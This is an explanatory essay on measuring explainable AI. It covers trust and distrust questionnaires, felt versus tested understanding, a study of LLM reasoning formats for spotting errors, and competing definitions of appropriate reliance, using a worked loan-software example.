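Newer questionnaires for AI can have the same problem. According to Ventura and colleagues, the Trust in AI Scale has 30 statements in six groups, one of which covers transparency. A researcher who used it to test whether transparency increases trust would partly be comparing transparency with itself. If the six groups counted equally and were uncorrelated, the transparency group would still correlate with the total at 1 ÷ √6, or about 0.41. A separate questionnaire that correlated at 0.5 with the transparency group, and not at all with the others, would then correlate with total trust at about 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.20. This is also the average correlation between explainability and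 trust in the meta-analysis of 90 studies. Overlapping questions could therefore produce a correlation of that size, but they do not explain the meta-analysis result, because those studies used many different measures.

Other designers measure the constructs separately. Ventura and colleagues also used a questionnaire with one score for perceived understanding and another for perceived performance. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, presents a narrower scale that measures how well people understand the inputs a model uses. One of its developers is Luca Longo, who co-wrote the 2020 review that called explainability a borrowed construct. A narrow scale is easier to validate, but this one doesn't measure whether people understand how the model uses those inputs. A loan applicant can know what "debt" means without knowing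 how the bank uses it.

Rewording a questionnaire can make its statements ambiguous. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted a trust scale so that people rated the explanation instead of the system. One statement became "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation", but explanations do not make decisions. A participant who agreed might have distrusted the model, thought the explanation false, or found it unclear.

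### One scale of trust or two

The questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues is the most common measure of trust in AI, although they designed it for automation in general. Seven of its twelve statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". In 2000, Jian's team found that the two kinds of answer were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 and −0.96) and treated them as one scale.

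In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and completed the questionnaire after each. The AI worked well in one video and failed badly in the other, with the car apparently not slowing for a pedestrian or the chatbot claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

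Scharowski and colleagues compared two statistical models of the answers. A model with one factor, running from distrust to trust, fitted poorly, scoring 0.887 on an index where 0.95 or more indicates a good fit. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952. The two factors had a correlation of −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. Positive feelings were also more strongly correlated with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

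The better model still fell short on another index, scoring 0.103 where good models score below 0.06. Scharowski and colleagues also admit that the two factors might reflect the wording, because people sometimes misread or skim negative statements. Their recommendation to report two scores still seems sensible, since readers can combine the scores later but can't recover them from a total. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) similarly objects to reversing the distrust answers and adding them to the rest.

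To see what a single score can hide, suppose that two loan officers complete the questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 7. The usual combined score is:

combined = [7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)] ÷ 12

| Loan officer | Trust | Distrust | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the software | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| Relies on it for employees but double-checks it for the self-employed | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.67 |

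Both officers get the same combined score, although the first has no opinion yet and the second has learned where the software fails and may be using it very well.

Questionnaire scores did differ depending on whether the AI worked. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not. But most people can spot an arithmetic error as obvious as getting 50 and 5,000 the wrong way round, and explanations are supposed to help with errors that are much harder to notice.

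People may also fail to distinguish between constructs that researchers define carefully. When Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate each of an AI's assessments for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, the three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93).

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring each construct with more than one method. Suppose applicants' ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.7 with their ratings of trust, but at only 0.2 with their results on a test of understanding. The ratings of understanding would then probably reflect whether people liked the software rather than how well they understood it.

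### Felt and tested understanding

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), in the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, distinguishes self-reported understanding, which people rate themselves, from observed understanding, which they have to demonstrate. The report recommends measuring both. The difference between them shows whether people are over- or underconfident about how much they understand.

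In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues examined this difference in two studies, one with 40 participants and one with 107 online workers. People without technical training saw feature attributions for individual predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. This resembles the classic result with zips and can openers, and it means that ratings will depend on whether researchers ask for them before or after a test.

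Researchers can also use empty explanations to check a questionnaire. In the 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, an empty explanation for a food recommendation produced about as much trust as a real one. The study had 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two explanations were equally good at gaining trust. But its design is useful, because a questionnaire that gave both explanations the same score for understanding would be measuring something else.

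*Measures for explainable AI* lists several ways to test what people know about an AI system. Researchers can ask them to predict the system's output for a new case, find mistakes planted in an explanation, or explain the system in their own words. Each test has weaknesses. Predictions are quick to collect, but a person may predict correctly for the wrong reason. People's own explanations reveal more about how they think, but take a long time to analyse.

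Even a simple prediction test is easy to design badly. If the bank refuses eight of the ten cases in the test, an applicant who always answers "refused" will score 80 per cent without understanding anything. The questions also have to cover cases that the explanation didn't. If the letter says that a debt of 10 would have been low enough, asking about a debt of 10 tests only whether she read it, whereas asking about an income of 44 and a debt of 12 tests whether she can apply the rule.

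At Dagstuhl, Timo Speith pointed out that "understanding" can refer to the explanation, the output or the model. An applicant might understand the sentence about a debt of 10, and why the bank refused her, but be unable to say how the model would treat her neighbour. Researchers who want to know whether she can contest her refusal need to test whether she understands the output, while an auditor who wants to know whether the bank discriminates needs to understand the model.

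Different tests of understanding do not always agree, as the apartment-price experiments showed. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting what an AI would decide, did not match results when people made real decisions with its help. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people made those decisions either. Both findings count against the predictive validity of these measures, and the finding about artificial tasks shows that an objective test can still measure the wrong thing.

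### Six ways to show the same reasoning

A more recent experiment, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), compared which explanations people preferred with how well they found errors in them. The language model GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and presented its reasoning in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in all six, then inserted one error into some of the reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors, rated the formats and chose a favourite.

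| Format | Chose it as favourite | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 95.5 per cent | 4.12 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26 per cent | 19.2 per cent | 57.1 per cent | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 90.5 per cent | 3.28 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14 per cent | 17.4 per cent | 52.2 per cent | 3.08 |
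| Direct answer | 6 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 60.0 per cent | 3.66 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 73.2 per cent | 3.61 |

Participants' favourite format, a plan followed by the solution, had more than twice as many false alarms (errors reported in correct reasoning) as plain steps, and people located far fewer of the real errors in it. Participants thought the series of smaller problems was the best format for evaluating an answer critically, but it had the most false alarms.

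These figures come from very few answers. The favourite format won by 13 votes to 11. Each person judged only one piece of reasoning per format in this task, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 19.2 per cent match two and five false alarms in 26 answers. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors is more convincing, although Lim and colleagues inserted errors into the factual problems in only two of the formats, so people did not search for quite the same errors in each format.

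Participants' ratings only partly matched their performance. They rated plain steps the easiest to understand and did best with them. But they rated the series of smaller problems harder to understand than the plan, even though they located 90.5 per cent of errors in the series and 57.1 per cent in the plan. Choosing between these two by ratings alone would therefore have meant choosing the plan, where participants found fewer of the errors.

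### What researchers measure in practice

Most research on explainable AI includes no tests with people. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent, included a study with people. They searched for terms that suggested human evaluation, so they would have missed studies that described their participants differently. Some of the other papers, such as proofs about how hard an explanation is to compute, may not have needed participants. Still, the true share would have to be many times higher for testing with people to be normal.

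Researchers have no shortage of things to measure. In preliminary results that Speith presented at Dagstuhl, 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, many with overlapping names or unclear definitions. The seminar's own list of central criteria is much shorter:

| Criterion | How researchers could assess it |
|---|---|
| Self-reported understanding | Ratings of statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave" |
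| Observed understanding | Questions with correct answers |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Changing what the explanation calls important and checking the output |
| Stability | Comparing explanations for similar cases |
| Joint performance | Accuracy of the person and the AI together |
| Self-reported trust | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | Recording when people follow the system's advice |

Stumpf and colleagues advise checking the explanation technically before showing it to people, and choosing criteria to suit the use. This is good advice, because a user study of a false explanation can show only how well it misleads people. Their suggestion for auditors is odd, however. They list self-reported trust among the most important measures and say that the auditor should believe that they trust the system, but an explanation that helped an auditor discover discrimination ought to reduce that trust.

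Measures of reliance avoid some problems of questionnaires because they record what people do. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviewed 22 studies, found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the traditional definition, which is that the person ends up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten others counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two answers was right. The remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

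The choice can change the verdict on the same person. Suppose a loan officer answers 100 yes-or-no cases, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

By the traditional definition, she followed right advice in 72 of 80 cases, or 90 per cent. But in 70 of these she already had the right answer. When she was wrong and the AI was right, she accepted its advice in only 2 of 10 cases, and when the AI was wrong and she was right, she kept her answer in 4 of 10. The second definition is better for testing whether an explanation helps her choose between her own judgement and the AI's. It leaves out the last row, though, where a really good explanation might have shown her that both were wrong.

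The reviewed experiments were also far from ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Studies need to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they ignore correct advice, but 13 measured the first and only eight measured the second.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. Researchers who borrow a questionnaire from psychology because it is well known may therefore be using one that was never properly tested there.

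### What a defensible measurement would contain

Anyone who claims that loan software is explainable should say who it is explainable to and what those people need to do. For the bank, these people could be applicants who were refused a loan and have to decide whether to appeal and what to change before applying again. Students who imagine being refused are easier to recruit, but they may read the letter less carefully than someone who needs the money.

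The bank would first check that the explanation was faithful to the formula. It would then compare the explanation with an empty notice, as in the disclosure test described earlier, and ask all the applicants about cases that neither document mentioned. It would need to report felt understanding, trust and distrust separately. It could assess disclosure by counting what the document reveals instead of asking whether the bank seems open, and assess leakage by hiring attackers, as in the privacy test described earlier. The results might look like this:

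| Measure | Empty notice | "Your debt was too high" | Exact counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if questions answered correctly | 50 per cent | 56 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Facts about the rule disclosed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Incomes that attackers recovered | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |

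If the bank averaged felt understanding and trust, the exact counterfactual would score lowest, at 4.55, behind the empty notice at 4.65. Yet applicants learned the most from the counterfactual, which also exposed the most about them. No statistical method can determine how much privacy a better explanation is worth, and a single explainability score would hide that judgment in its weights. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue openly about such judgments instead of hiding them in a formula, where those affected are least able to object.

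Somebody also has to decide what result is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a 90 per cent success rate in surgery. It would be extraordinary for a spinal surgeon, but a specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist problem, might be in trouble if the rate fell any lower. Similarly, a regulator might accept 70 per cent on the what-if questions for a phone contract but demand more for a mortgage.
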